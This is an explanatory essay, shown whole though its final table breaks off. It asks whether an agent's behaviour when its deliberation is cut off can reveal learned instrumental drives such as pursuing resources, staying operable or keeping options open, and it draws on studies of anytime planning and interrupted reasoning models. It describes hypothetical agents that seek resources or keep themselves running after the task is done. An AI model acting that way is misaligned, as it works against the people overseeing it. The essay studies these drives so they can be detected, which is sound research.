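# Timeout defaults in learned agents and the instrumental drives they may carry

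## What is a timeout default, and what would it mean for one to carry a drive?

A timeout default is what an agent does when time runs out before it has finished thinking. For example, a delivery robot has a parcel for a room at the far end of an office floor. Its planner, the program that compares routes, has a fixed time to pick one. Someone has blocked the usual corridor, so the planner starts again, and the time limit stops it halfway. The robot still has to do something, and it turns toward its charger even though its battery is full.

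The parcel arrives only a minute late, but charging cannot help this delivery, so the turn needs another explanation. The corridor with the charger may happen to be a sensible way round, or the robot may have turned left at this corner so often that it does so whatever lies there. Or training may have given it a pull toward chargers themselves, which full planning normally overrules but which affected its behavior when planning stopped. Such a pull is a nuisance in an office robot, but a similar pull toward having more money, servers or access rights would be much worse in a system that handles them, and it would show up when the system was too hurried to reason carefully.

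### Thinking against the clock

Deliberation is the computation an agent does on its current decision before it acts. For the robot, this is a search through routes; for a language model, it may be a written chain of reasoning. The cut-off is the moment when a limit on time, steps or tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) ends deliberation early.

Computer scientists have used cut-offs for decades because, as Zilberstein (1996) explains in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, computing the best answer is in many settings either infeasible or not worthwhile. One remedy is the anytime algorithm. Dean and Boddy characterised it in 1988 by two properties, which *Anytime Algorithms for Speech Parsing?* repeats: it can be stopped at any time and still give some answer, and its answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. Only the second property requires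 deliberation. *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (2025), a paper on programs that find objects in images, points out that any model has a trivial anytime version, which returns a fixed default output until the real computation finishes.

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) gives an early account of why a system might use an answer that never improves. In its example, an automated system in an intensive-care unit is monitoring a patient whose breathing is changing fast, and it needs the probability of some condition before it commits to a costly treatment. Horvitz separates an answer's quality for the decision from the value lost by waiting for it. The answer's net value is its quality times a multiplier that starts at one and falls toward zero as the system waits. Random simulation refines the probability slowly but keeps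 refining it. A cruder method, which starts with the most important parts of the medical model, does better early and worse later. A default rule takes very little computation, and more computing time does not refine its answer.

Some made-up numbers show when the default can still be the better choice. Suppose it is worth 0.4 as soon as the system needs it, while the simulation takes ten minutes to produce an answer worth 0.9. If delay halves an answer's value every twenty minutes, the simulation is worth waiting for, because its answer is still worth about 0.64 when it arrives. If the patient's blood pressure drops and delay halves the value every two minutes instead, the same answer is worth only about 0.03, so the default is better. Horvitz's own curves are also qualitative sketches, not measurements. He suggested that storing such ready-made policies, which he called "compiled", may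 be worthwhile for actions that are very important, very frequent or often urgent.

His default has two safeguards that a trained agent's default may lack. Its designers included it for a purpose they could state, whereas a default that comes from training may have no purpose that anyone chose. A supervising program also compares it with the alternatives before using it.

### Reward, value and the cache

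A policy is a mapping from situations to actions. Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues (1993), in *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Sequential Decision Making*, built one for a simulated robot much like the one above, on a map of the fourth floor of Brown University's computer science department. The robot could be in 166 places and face four ways, giving 664 states, and it had five actions, including staying put. The planner started with a small set of states, then enlarged the set and improved the policy as time allowed. For every state outside the set, a collection of reflexes supplied default behaviour. If the planner had only just started, the robot would therefore rely almost entirely on its reflexes.

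Dean and colleagues defined the robot's task through reward, a number the agent receives at each step and tries to collect as much of as it can. They set the reward at 0 in the target location and −1 everywhere else, so the best policy was the one that got there soonest. Value is how much reward the agent can expect from a state onward. If we add a battery and a charger to this scheme, a step spent charging earns −1, like any other step away from the target. The charger still has a high value when the battery is nearly flat, because the robot will never reach the target without it, but when the battery is full it has no more value than the next stretch of corridor.

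Recalculating values takes time, so a learning agent usually stores them. A cached value is a stored estimate of how much future reward a state or action leads to, and a cached policy is a learned mapping from situations to actions that the agent uses without planning again. Either can be accurate. But if an agent learns the charger's value mostly when its battery is low, and the estimate depends too little on the battery gauge or the current job, the estimate will stay high even when the battery is full.

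An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference with a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy, and an assistant that watches her choose cannot tell which. If it wrongly assumes she likes them, it will keep cooking vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

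They also give a small model in which the gap between reward and value is easy to compute. An agent moves between a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1 and a goal with a large reward M. An attempt to move from the common state to the intermediate state succeeds with a small probability ε per step. The agent can then stay in the intermediate state or move on to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the common state. The best policy always tries to move on, and its average reward per step is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or about 0.19 when M = 20 and ε = 1/100. With these numbers, the intermediate state has the lowest reward, but its value is about 18.6 higher than the common state's because the goal is one step away.

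Now suppose that someone infers the reward from human choices and, because people like to be near the goal, assigns the intermediate state a reward of 1. Under this mistaken reward, staying there forever yields 1 per step, compared with about 0.21 for moving on, so an agent that maximises it stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

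In the ladder example, a means has turned into an end because the reward is wrong, so more deliberation would only make the agent better at staying on the rung. The delivery robot may have a narrower problem with its timeout default. Its reward and planner may both be right, and only the stored estimates it falls back on may treat the charger as worth having for its own sake.

### The drives at issue

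Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues that some means are useful for such a wide range of ends that agents with quite different goals are likely to pursue them, a thesis called instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) shows that there is still dispute over how wide that range is and how hard agents would press for such means.

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Bostrom lists five instrumental drives, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. Later writers on power-seeking added keeping options open. Three drives are relevant to timeout defaults.

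- **Resources**: energy, money, computing time, tools and whatever else widens what the agent can do.
- **Operability**: the agent's continued ability to run and act, which takes power, access and working parts.
- **Option preservation**: keeping many future states or actions within reach, for instance by putting off steps that the agent cannot undo.

All of these are often worth pursuing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states a small theorem that if an agent gains new options at no loss of reward, and the old options stay as good as they were, the best expected value it can achieve cannot fall. This is because the agent can still choose its best old option. That value may not rise either, and the theorem does not establish whether a learned policy would use the extra options. In practice, gaining options or keeping them open usually reduces reward. For example, a robot that waits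 at a junction to keep both corridors open receives a reward of −1 for every step it waits.

Such means are also useful only for a limited time. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) takes up Stuart Russell's remark that one can't fetch coffee if one is dead, and adds that survival then helps only until the coffee is fetched. An agent that keeps protecting its own operation after the coffee has arrived, with no further job to do, shows a terminalized drive, which is a tendency to pursue a former instrumental goal even where it no longer helps the task.

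*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses "drive" in an older and somewhat different sense, for tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted" in any sufficiently advanced system. Omohundro derived these tendencies from what goal-seeking would lead such a system to do, so his agent seeks resources because they serve its goal. A terminalized drive needs no such reason when the agent acts, which is why it could survive in a default, where no reasoning takes place.

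### Useful action, stale habit or terminalized drive

All three explanations fit a single turn by the robot at one corner, but they predict different behavior if someone rearranges the building. Suppose the charger was always to the left during training, and the battery is now full.

| Change to the scene | Useful action | Stale habit | Terminalized drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left-hand corridor no longer leads anywhere the parcel has to go | The robot stops turning left | It still turns left | It still turns left |
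| The charger now stands to the right, the parcel's route runs straight ahead | It goes straight ahead | It turns left, toward nothing | It turns right |
| A shelf of spare batteries, of a kind the robot has never used, replaces the charger on the right | It goes straight ahead | It turns left | It turns right, if the drive is broad enough |

A stale habit ties a movement to a place rather than to an object, so the movement continues even if the charger disappears. A terminalized drive pursues that object wherever it is. To tell them apart, we can test whether the tendency persists when its object is useless for the task, and whether it generalises to new places and new forms of the object. Animal psychologists have long tested persistence through outcome devaluation, in which they make a food worthless to an animal and watch whether the animal still works for it.

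Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a toy world that rewarded it for opening boxes, each of which took one key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was worth picking up. At test time there were more keys than boxes, and the agent still competently collected many keys, most of which no longer opened anything. This is evidence of persistence, but evidence of generalisation would require the agent to seek an unfamiliar sort of key or some other thing that opens boxes. Ngo and colleagues illustrate generalisation with an analogy to people, who grew up seeking the approval of those around them and now seek it from strangers across the world through social media, which their ancestors never had.

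The test is less clear-cut in practice than in the table. A robot whose battery gauge has failed will also head for the charger, wherever it stands, which is sensible given what the robot can detect. So persistence counts as evidence only if the agent has the information that the object is useless and can use that information in other decisions. Ngo and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent that fails in a new situation because it is incompetent from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. Most stale habits are probably cases of incompetence.

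Generalisation also comes in degrees. A robot that follows anything with the shape and colour of its old charger but ignores the spare batteries has a drive toward a certain look more than toward energy. It seems reasonable to call that a narrow drive, though others could fairly call it an elaborate habit. The wider the range of forms of a resource an agent follows, and the less they have in common apart from their use, the harder it is to explain its behaviour without something like a drive toward resources.

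The matching test for operability is whether the agent acts to stay on after the job is done, when it must give something up to do so. For options, the test is whether the agent keeps giving something up to hold two routes open when it already has the information about which one is right.

Even if a robot passed every version of the test, that would not show that the time limit made it turn toward the charger. If it also heads there after planning to the end, the cut-off did not cause the turn. A time limit could even weaken the tendency to seek resources. Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments concern agents that pursue resources because resources would serve their goals, and an agent that has to work this out by deliberating might pursue them less when a limit stops it early. Whether the drive is in the cache, meaning the stored policy or stored values, is therefore a separate question from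 whether a cut-off lets the drive determine the action, and both need evidence.

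## What does an agent do when its thinking is cut off?

When an agent's thinking is cut off, its action may come from a constant set by a programmer, an unfinished search, a network that picks a move without searching, or a language model answering from incomplete reasoning. An instrumental drive, such as a pull toward chargers, can affect the action only if some part of this fallback was learned, so the designers' choice of fallback matters a great deal.

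### A fixed action

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built the simplest arrangement into Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three video games for language models. Most tests of such agents freeze the world while the model reasons, but these games move on at a fixed rate. The program gives the agent a set time to think and then runs one line of code:

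`action = agent.act() or DEFAULT_ACTION`

If the agent has an action ready, the game uses it. Otherwise the game uses the default, which the designers chose before any agent played.

In *Freeway*, the player crosses several lanes of traffic and returns to the start if hit by a car. In *Snake*, the player steers a snake toward apples that disappear after a while. The snake grows with each apple, so a greedy route can trap it. In *Overcooked*, the player and a scripted partner cook and serve onion soup. When the agent's thinking is cut off, the default is to keep moving in the same direction in *Freeway* and *Snake*, and to stand idle in *Overcooked*.

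Training cannot put a preference into a constant default, because training changes the agent's weights (the numbers inside its network) and the constant is not one of them. The designers might still choose a constant that happens to favor the agent's resources or operation, and it is harder to say whether even standing idle is neutral. A "keep moving" rule adds no drive of its own, but it can prolong the effect of an earlier choice that came from one, because the agent chose the direction it was moving in. If the delivery robot has already turned toward its charger when the planner stops, the rule will take it the rest of the way.

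Sometimes the environment sets the default, without any code. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a model that plays *Tetris* and compares placements while the piece falls. It has time for this while the piece is high above the stack, but if it takes too long, the piece will land before the model can make the moves it has chosen.

Wen and colleagues measured time in tokens so that their results would not depend on the speed of a particular computer. At the lowest time pressure, the game advanced one step for every 32,000 tokens the model wrote, and at the highest, one step for every 4,000. They compared three designs, mainly using two DeepSeek models. The planning agent used R1, which reasons at length, to plan a series of moves. The reactive agent used V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose one move per step. The combined agent, AgileThinker, ran both models at once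 and let V3 read R1's unfinished reasoning.

On a scale where 1 is the best score in each game, the planning agent fell from 0.92 at 32,000 tokens per step to 0.05 at 4,000, while AgileThinker fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The reactive agent did about equally well at every speed because it always finished in time, but it could not look far ahead. With steps of 8,000 tokens, it scored 0.89 on easy versions of the games and 0.15 on hard ones. The agents ranked in the same order when Wen and colleagues replaced tokens with real time, with a step every six minutes. The planning agent then scored 0.12 in *Freeway*, 0.04 in *Snake* and 0 in *Overcooked*.

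The planning agent collapses for two reasons, which cannot be told apart from the score alone. While R1 is still reasoning, the agent takes the default action. When R1 finishes, its plan may be out of date. In one game of *Snake*, R1 correctly worked out that the nearest apple led into a trap, but it had reasoned about an old position, and the snake followed the plan into a wall.

Wen and colleagues also tried cutting off R1's reasoning at the limit and making it answer. This scored 0.01, against 0.39 for V3. In the games, they found that R1 took meaningful actions mainly when its reasoning fit within the limit, and that forced truncation typically produced no-ops, actions that send no command. Some of these may come from the rule that applies the default whenever the model gives no valid action. If so, those no-ops are not evidence of what R1 has learned, and a model could have a strong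 preference that never shows at the cut-off because the rule always applies the default instead.

### A search that stops early

A planner that looks ahead seldom reaches the end of the task. When the time runs out, it has followed a number of paths for a few steps each, and each path ends in a leaf, the last state the planner has considered. The usual way to score a path of *d* steps is to add up the rewards along it and then add the cached value of the leaf, which stands in for everything that happens afterwards:

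V(path) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_d + γᵈ · V_cached(leaf)

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. For a path of two steps, the score is r₁ + γr₂ + γ² · V_cached(leaf). Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019) work through this example in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*.

The delivery robot shows how a cached value can introduce a preference. Suppose its destination is six steps along the corridor. The charger is two steps in the other direction, so it is eight steps from the destination. The battery is full, each step earns −1 until the robot arrives, and γ is 0.9. After two steps toward the destination, the rest of the journey is worth −3.4, and the cached value is correct. At the charger, the rest of the journey is worth −5.7, but suppose training has left the cached value too high, at −2.5.

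If the planner has time to look only two steps ahead, the corridor scores −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × (−3.4), or about −4.7. The charger scores −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × (−2.5), or about −3.9, so the robot turns toward the charger. With three steps, it can go to the charger and wait there for one step, which scores −4.5 and still beats the corridor. With four steps, the charger's best score is −5.1 and the robot takes the corridor. The error in the cache is the same throughout, but each further step of planning multiplies its weight by 0.9, and by the fourth step it is too small to change the action. In this example, shortening the time limit is enough to reveal a bias toward the charger that doesn't affect the robot's choice when it plans further ahead.

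The robot would also stay at the charger once it got there, because in a two-step search waiting scores −3.9 and leaving scores −5.7. It would behave much like the *Montezuma's Revenge* agent on its ladder, even though its reward is correct.

In Sezener and colleagues' model, a cached value with variance σ² adds γ⁴σ² to the uncertainty of a two-step path and γ⁶σ² to that of a three-step path. The planner looks further along a path when it expects the improvement in its choice to be worth more than the reward it could have earned in that time. It therefore searches more when a cached value is very uncertain, if it has time. A value that is wrong but looks certain doesn't prompt this extra search, which would be worse for the robot.

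Cached values can also influence which paths the planner examines. Sezener and colleagues simulated an agent in the middle of a seven-by-seven grid with its goal in one corner. With no experience, the agent searched almost evenly in all directions. After learning values from ten sample runs starting in each square, it searched mostly toward the goal. This saves time when the values are right, but an inflated value for the charger could draw the search toward the charger and leave the corridor half explored when time ran out.

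Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, called this scheme plan-until-habit and tested whether people use it. At a search depth of zero, the formula leaves only the cached value, which is pure habit. If the search reaches the end of the task, the formula uses no cached value, which is pure planning. Depths in between combine the two.

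Thirty students in London played a game with three stages in each round. They first chose between two pictures. Each choice led to one particular pair of further pictures 70 percent of the time and to another pair otherwise. A second choice led, with the same odds, to one of four final pictures, only one of which held a reward. The reward stayed in one place for about five rounds and then moved. Fifteen students had two seconds for each response, and the other fifteen had 700 milliseconds.

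Rounds in which an unusual transition came just before a reward helped reveal how far ahead a player planned. Suppose a player's first choice led where it usually does, the second led somewhere unusual, and the player won. A player who plans to the end aims for the winning picture, which in this game means changing the first choice. A player who plans one step and then relies on habit aims for the pair of pictures that came before the win, and so repeats the first choice.

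The students with two seconds showed a stronger pattern of full planning than those with 700 milliseconds. In the model that best fit the choices, plan-until-habit had more weight in the 700-millisecond group. Neither group's first choices looked like pure habit. At the second stage, where only one step remained to plan, habit had an average weight of 0.37 with two seconds and 0.59 with 700 milliseconds.

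This is direct evidence that hurried people plan less deeply and use stored values sooner, though the groups were small. The hurried group also played 500 rounds while the other group played 350, and the extra practice may have strengthened its habits. All the students knew the time limit, so they could settle for a shallow plan from the start, which an agent cannot do if the cut-off is unexpected.

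Some people seem to adjust how much habit influences them even when they hurry. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* describes an experiment with a 600-millisecond time limit, in which a learned sequence of actions sometimes suited the goal and sometimes conflicted with it. The habit's influence varied with how many times people had repeated the sequence, and the best estimate was that at least half of them adjusted that influence according to whether the habit suited the goal. If a machine could do the same, a drive in its cached responses would matter less when its thinking is cut off than the robot example suggests.

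### A policy without search

Some planners contain a faster component that can act on its own. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) uses planners modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. In these planners, a neural network proposes moves and a tree search tries out their consequences. The network takes about two milliseconds to propose a move, while the search takes longer and usually finds a better one.

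Their versions of *Pac-Man*, *Tetris* and *Snake* keep running during the search. If the search takes four frames, the network makes the first three moves alone and the search supplies the fourth. The search simulates those three moves so that it plans from the position in which its own move will be played. Among the fixed settings, a search of three frames worked best in *Pac-Man* and *Tetris*, so the fallback, the network without search, made two of every three moves.

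Muppidi and colleagues then trained a small second network to choose how long to search each time. The average score rose from 2,149 to 2,370 in *Pac-Man* and from 27.6 to 45.6 in *Tetris*. In *Pac-Man*, the network tended to choose the shortest search when a ghost was near. That is sensible play, but if the agent had a bad habit, the planner would be least likely to correct it when there was little time to recover.

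A raw policy of this sort assigns a probability to each action without comparing their consequences, so it can favor the charger even if it stores no estimate of the charger's value. In AlphaZero-style training, the network learns to imitate the moves that the search chooses. If the search overrated chargers during training, the network would learn to head for them, and it might keep doing so after someone corrected the values.

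The network also influences the search by guiding which moves it examines. A preference in the network may therefore carry over into the planned moves, unless the search runs long enough to override it. So if the robot's quick and planned moves did not differ, the network might have no preference for chargers, or the preference might affect both kinds of move.

### A language model that has to answer now

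A reasoning model writes out its reasoning one token at a time and then writes an answer. To cut the reasoning short, a program closes the reasoning section, opens the answer section and lets the model continue. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced a version of this in 2025 called budget forcing. Their program can stop the reasoning at a fixed number of tokens or prolong it by adding the word "wait" when the model is about to finish.

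A step limit ends the task after a set number of actions but leaves the agent free to deliberate on each one. For example, the prompt in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) lists how many actions the agent has taken and how many remain, and asks for the action most likely to complete the task within that limit. The agent's last action before the limit is a timeout default only if something also interrupts the reasoning behind it.

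A forced answer depends on both the model's trained weights and its unfinished reasoning. If the delivery robot ran on a language model and its reasoning had covered only the charger when time ran out, it might answer "charger" simply because it had not yet reached the corridor. We can't tell from a single forced answer whether the weights or the unfinished reasoning was responsible.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, studied what models do when interrupted partway through math and programming problems. For each problem, they first recorded the model's full reasoning, then cut it at points between 10 and 90 percent of its length. A hard interrupt closed the reasoning section, and a stricter version also began the answer in the required format. A soft interrupt only inserted a request such as "Please answer faster" and let the model continue.

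After hard interrupts, the models behaved much like anytime algorithms, in that later interrupts generally gave more accurate answers, with a few exceptions for a model called Magistral. But on hard problems the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. After an early interrupt, the answer could be up to ten times as long as usual. The stricter interrupt made mathematics answers shorter but somewhat less accurate. It had little effect in programming, where the models often kept reasoning in code comments.

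Leakage makes a timeout default hard to observe. The experimenter closes the reasoning section and assumes the answer shows what the model does without further thought, but the model has deliberated for several pages in the answer itself. Counting reasoning tokens would miss this, so a test has to limit the length of the answer as well.

Soft interrupts caused a different failure, which Wu and colleagues call panic. The term describes a pattern in the output, not a feeling. In panic, a model asked to hurry ends its reasoning after using less than one percent of the space it had left, although nothing forces it to stop. The request did little harm on easy problems, but accuracy on hard ones fell by up to 30 percent, and Wu and colleagues attribute up to 80 percent of that loss to panic.

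Training or prompting a model to be brief may not help. Wu and colleagues also tried Chain of Draft, which has the model reason in short notes. When asked to hurry after 30 percent of its reasoning on competition mathematics, the model panicked in 13.1 percent of cases with Chain of Draft and 3.8 percent with normal reasoning.

A program that cuts off a model's reasoning can ask a different model for the answer. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) cut off seven reasoning models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The models averaged 65.5 percent correct with a limit of 500 tokens, 71.7 percent with 1,500, and 76.9 percent with no limit. They then gave the unfinished reasoning to Jev, a model that scores the available options in one pass without writing any text. With the 1,500-token limit, Jev's answers raised the average to 75.8 percent.

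Some of this gain comes from Jev's prior knowledge, since it answered 68 percent correctly when given only the questions. The result still shows that the choice of answerer affects what happens at the cut-off. If a similar model chose the robot's actions, the robot's timeout default would depend on that model's learned preferences as well as on the reasoning it received.

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested agents with a fixed default and agents with forced answers on the same games. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, on *Snake* and on *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses lanes of traffic. The game advances after a set number of tokens. If the model has not produced an action by then, the game applies a NULL action, so the game moves on and the agent does nothing.

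One agent, which Schneider and colleagues call synchronous, had trained only in games that did not advance until it acted. A second trained with budget forcing and had to act before every update. A third, reactive agent never reasoned, and a fourth used the synchronous agent within AgileThinker. The researchers' own method, real-time reasoning training, differs from these in three ways: the model trains in games that keep running whether or not it has acted, it receives new observations while still reasoning, and the time between updates shrinks gradually from 1,600 tokens during training.

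When the time per update was cut from 400 tokens to 50, the synchronous agent lost at least 97 percent of its reward on all tasks. AgileThinker lost 60 percent on the kinds of task used in training and 52 percent on unfamiliar tasks. The agent with budget forcing lost 43 and 54 percent, and the one with real-time reasoning training lost 18 and 31 percent. The reactive agent earned the same low reward at every speed, but its reward was 28 percent lower on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. A policy without reasoning seems to adapt less well to new tasks, as one would also expect of a stale habit.

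In *Snake*, Schneider and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. With 50 tokens per update, the synchronous agent earned 0.02 of the possible reward on familiar tasks. Training in games that do not wait for the agent raised this to 0.55, new observations during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and the gradual increase in speed raised it to 0.85. On the unfamiliar task, the complete method earned only 0.60.

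They also sorted the failures in *Frogger* into two kinds. In a logic error, the agent makes a bad move, such as stepping in front of a car it could have seen. In a real-time error, it fails by not acting, as when a car hits the frog while the model is still reasoning. The table gives the results for an unfamiliar task in which the frog had to cross the road and return.

| Training | Failed by inaction, 400 → 50 tokens | Failed by a bad move, 400 → 50 tokens | Succeeded, 400 → 50 tokens |
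|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 50.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 49.2% → 0% |
| Budget forcing | 0% → 0% | 2.8% → 75.8% | 97.2% → 24.2% |
| Real-time reasoning training | 3.4% → 19.0% | 2.0% → 11.7% | 94.6% → 69.3% |

At 50 tokens, the first two agents face the same deadline and both usually fail. The agent with budget forcing always gives an answer, so its failures come from moves it chose. The synchronous agent has no answer ready, so the game applies the default action, NULL, and the frog stands still. The programmers wrote that default into the game, but someone who watched only this agent might conclude that the model had learned to be cautious or to keep its options open.

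Schneider and colleagues tested one small model in simple games and measured time in tokens, so their percentages may not hold for larger agents. The difference between acting badly and failing to act still applies to them, because it depends on how the agent's loop works. Before attributing an action at a cut-off to a learned drive, a researcher has to know whether the agent chose that action.

### Bad moves and drives

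A timeout default can carry a drive if learned values or weights help choose the action. This is true of a shallow search, a raw policy and a forced answer, but not of a constant action, unless it repeats something the agent chose earlier. This follows from how the defaults work. The experiments with games and exam problems were not designed to test whether training actually puts a drive there.

These studies measured how well an agent performs when it has too little time. Wen and colleagues counted the steps a player took, the apples it ate and the points it earned in *Overcooked*. A player in that game earns 3 points for picking up a dish and 20 for serving soup, so a reader can't tell from the total whether it kept picking up dishes it had no use for. Wu and colleagues checked whether answers were correct. Schneider and colleagues came closest to describing what the agent did. They separated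 bad moves from missing ones but did not ask what the bad moves had in common.

Two other methods record the choice itself. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) presents StreamStop, a controller that checks an agent's reasoning at intervals and either waits for more or has the model act on what it has written so far. To collect training data, its developers recorded the action the model would take at each checkpoint and the action it took after reasoning to the end. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers elicited the model's preferred action at finer intervals, at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions, and noted when the preference stopped changing.

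Records like these show what an agent would do if its time ran out at any moment, and how far that differs from its considered choice. An agent that has not finished thinking will often choose badly for ordinary reasons, so a difference alone would not be evidence of a drive. If the robot's mistakes have only ordinary causes, they should lead it to the charger about as often as to any other useless place that is equally near and familiar. A drive toward energy would make it go to the charger by mistake more often than that, even when it has the information that its battery is full.

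## How could training on many tasks put a general drive into the default?

Suppose the delivery robot trains on many jobs, and charging is the right first step in most of them. If some part of the robot has to choose actions without knowing the current job, it does well by learning to charge first. When a cut-off leaves that part in control, the robot heads for the charger even on a job where charging is useless. This can happen even though charging itself earns no reward and the robot never confuses a state's usefulness with its reward.

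The full argument for this policy route is an inference from separate experiments. Some show that a policy without goal information learns what its tasks have in common, and others show that hurried people fall back on generally useful actions. None of them tests a trained agent under a time limit on tasks that share an instrumental step.

### A default that does not know the task

Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, trained two policies side by side. The agent's policy, π, chooses every action and sees everything, including the goal. The default policy, π⁰, sees only part of the input. They wanted the default to speed up learning, and time limits played no part in their work. The two policies share one objective:

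L = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) − α γᵗ KL( π(aₜ | xₜ) ‖ π⁰(aₜ | xₜᴰ) ) ]

The first term is ordinary reward. At step t the agent earns r for taking action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over everything that might happen under the agent's policy. In the second term, x is the history so far and xᴰ is the part of it available to the default. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from the default's, and it is zero when they match. The constant α sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence.

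Suppose the default gives charging a probability of 0.75 and going directly to the destination 0.25. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is log(1/0.75), or 0.29, if the agent is certain to charge, and log(1/0.25), or 1.39, if it is certain to go direct. The less usual action therefore has to bring more reward to be worth taking.

The default affects only the second term, so the best default is the one that predicts the agent's actions most accurately from the default's inputs. Suppose four equally common jobs give the default the same input, and the agent charges first in three of them and goes direct in the fourth. A default that gives charging a probability of 50 percent has an average divergence of 0.69, and one that gives it 90 percent has 0.65. At 75 percent the average is 0.56, the lowest possible, so the best default matches how often the agent takes each action across these jobs.

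Galashov and colleagues derive the same result in general. The best default gives each action the agent's average probability of taking it across all histories that the default cannot distinguish, weighted by how often the agent enters each history. If the goal is hidden from the default, this average runs over goals, and the default learns behavior that is "generally useful regardless of the current goal". The objective does not favor any behavior in advance, so which behavior is generally useful depends on the tasks.

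The default averages across tasks only because it lacks information or capacity. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (Tirumala, Noh and colleagues, 2019) notes that a default with full information and enough capacity would just copy the agent's policy, including its goal.

In one experiment by Galashov and colleagues, a simulated four-legged walker went from target to target while its default received only information about the walker's own body, such as joint angles. The divergence was low between targets and rose sharply near a target, where the walker had to stop and turn. The default had learned to walk, and the goal mattered mainly where walking straight on was wrong. A default trained on one task also sped up learning on a new task in which the walker had to move a box, so what a default has learned can carry over to other tasks.

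Another experiment used DMLab-30, a set of thirty first-person games, with 648 possible actions. One version of the default received no input, so it could learn only a single list of action probabilities. After training, it moved forward about 70 percent of the time and backward about 10 percent. It also tended to turn right, which the researchers suggest helps an agent follow walls through unfamiliar maps.

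This is direct evidence that a default learns what its tasks share. The tasks here shared walking and moving forward, which have little to do with resources. The default also never acted on its own, because the agent's policy chose every action. This kind of default policy becomes a timeout default only if designers let it take over at the cut-off.

### A default that ignores the goal

Designers do not have to hide the goal to get this effect. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, gave a default network and a control network the same inputs, including a cue for the current goal. The networks had the same size and trained together on this objective:

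E[R] − λ[ L(π₀) + L(π | π₀) ]

R is reward, and L(π | π₀) is the same divergence penalty as before. The new term, L(π₀), penalizes complexity in the default network. It adds noise to the network's connections and favors those that work even when they are very noisy. Such connections can carry little information. λ sets the weight of both penalties. The idea is that a short description of past behavior is likely to be useful in new situations too. During training, the default network learned to ignore the goal cue.

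In the test most relevant to a cut-off, the agent moved through a grid with two possible goals, one of which had been more common in training. When the cue indicated the rarer goal, the complete agent went there from any starting point. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control network and let the default act alone, it always went to the more common goal, whatever the cue. They compare this with the behavior of people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps keep goals in mind. When these patients fail to reach a new place, they often end up at a familiar one, and frequent reminders of the goal help them.

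Something similar happened with the Stroop task, in which people see the name of a color printed in ink that may be a different color, and have to name the ink color. Reading the word is the practiced response. The default network learned to attend to the word and ignore both the ink and the instruction, and the control network overrode it mainly when the word and the ink conflicted.

Both networks in this agent produce an answer at every step, so removing one does not interrupt a long deliberation as a timeout would. The frequent goal had also earned reward in its own right, whereas a charger is only a means. The experiment does show that a network can receive goal information and still act as though it had none.

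### The recharge example

A simple formula describes what happens between full deliberation and none. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, use it for people with limited mental capacity:

π(a | s) ∝ P(a) exp(βQ(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s. P(a) is how often the agent takes that action across all states, and β sets how much the present state matters. To get probabilities, we compute the right-hand side for each action and divide by the total. The agent takes the best action for the present state when β is large, and increasingly follows its usual behavior as β falls toward zero. Tirumala and colleagues give a solution of the same form for the divergence objective, with the default policy in place of P and 1/α in place of β. A heavy penalty for leaving the default therefore has the same effect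 as a low β.

Now suppose the robot's battery is half full in all four jobs. Three destinations are so far away that it has to charge first. The fourth is close, and charging is no help. Let the right first step be worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the robot has learned all four jobs well, P(recharge) is 0.75. On the fourth job, the probability that it goes direct is

0.25e^β / (0.25e^β + 0.75) = e^β / (e^β + 3)

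The first results column below uses this expression. The second leaves out P to show how many of the mistakes would come from randomness alone. The last re-optimizes P, as the full theory requires.

| β | Goes direct, P fixed | Goes direct, no P | Goes direct, P re-optimized |
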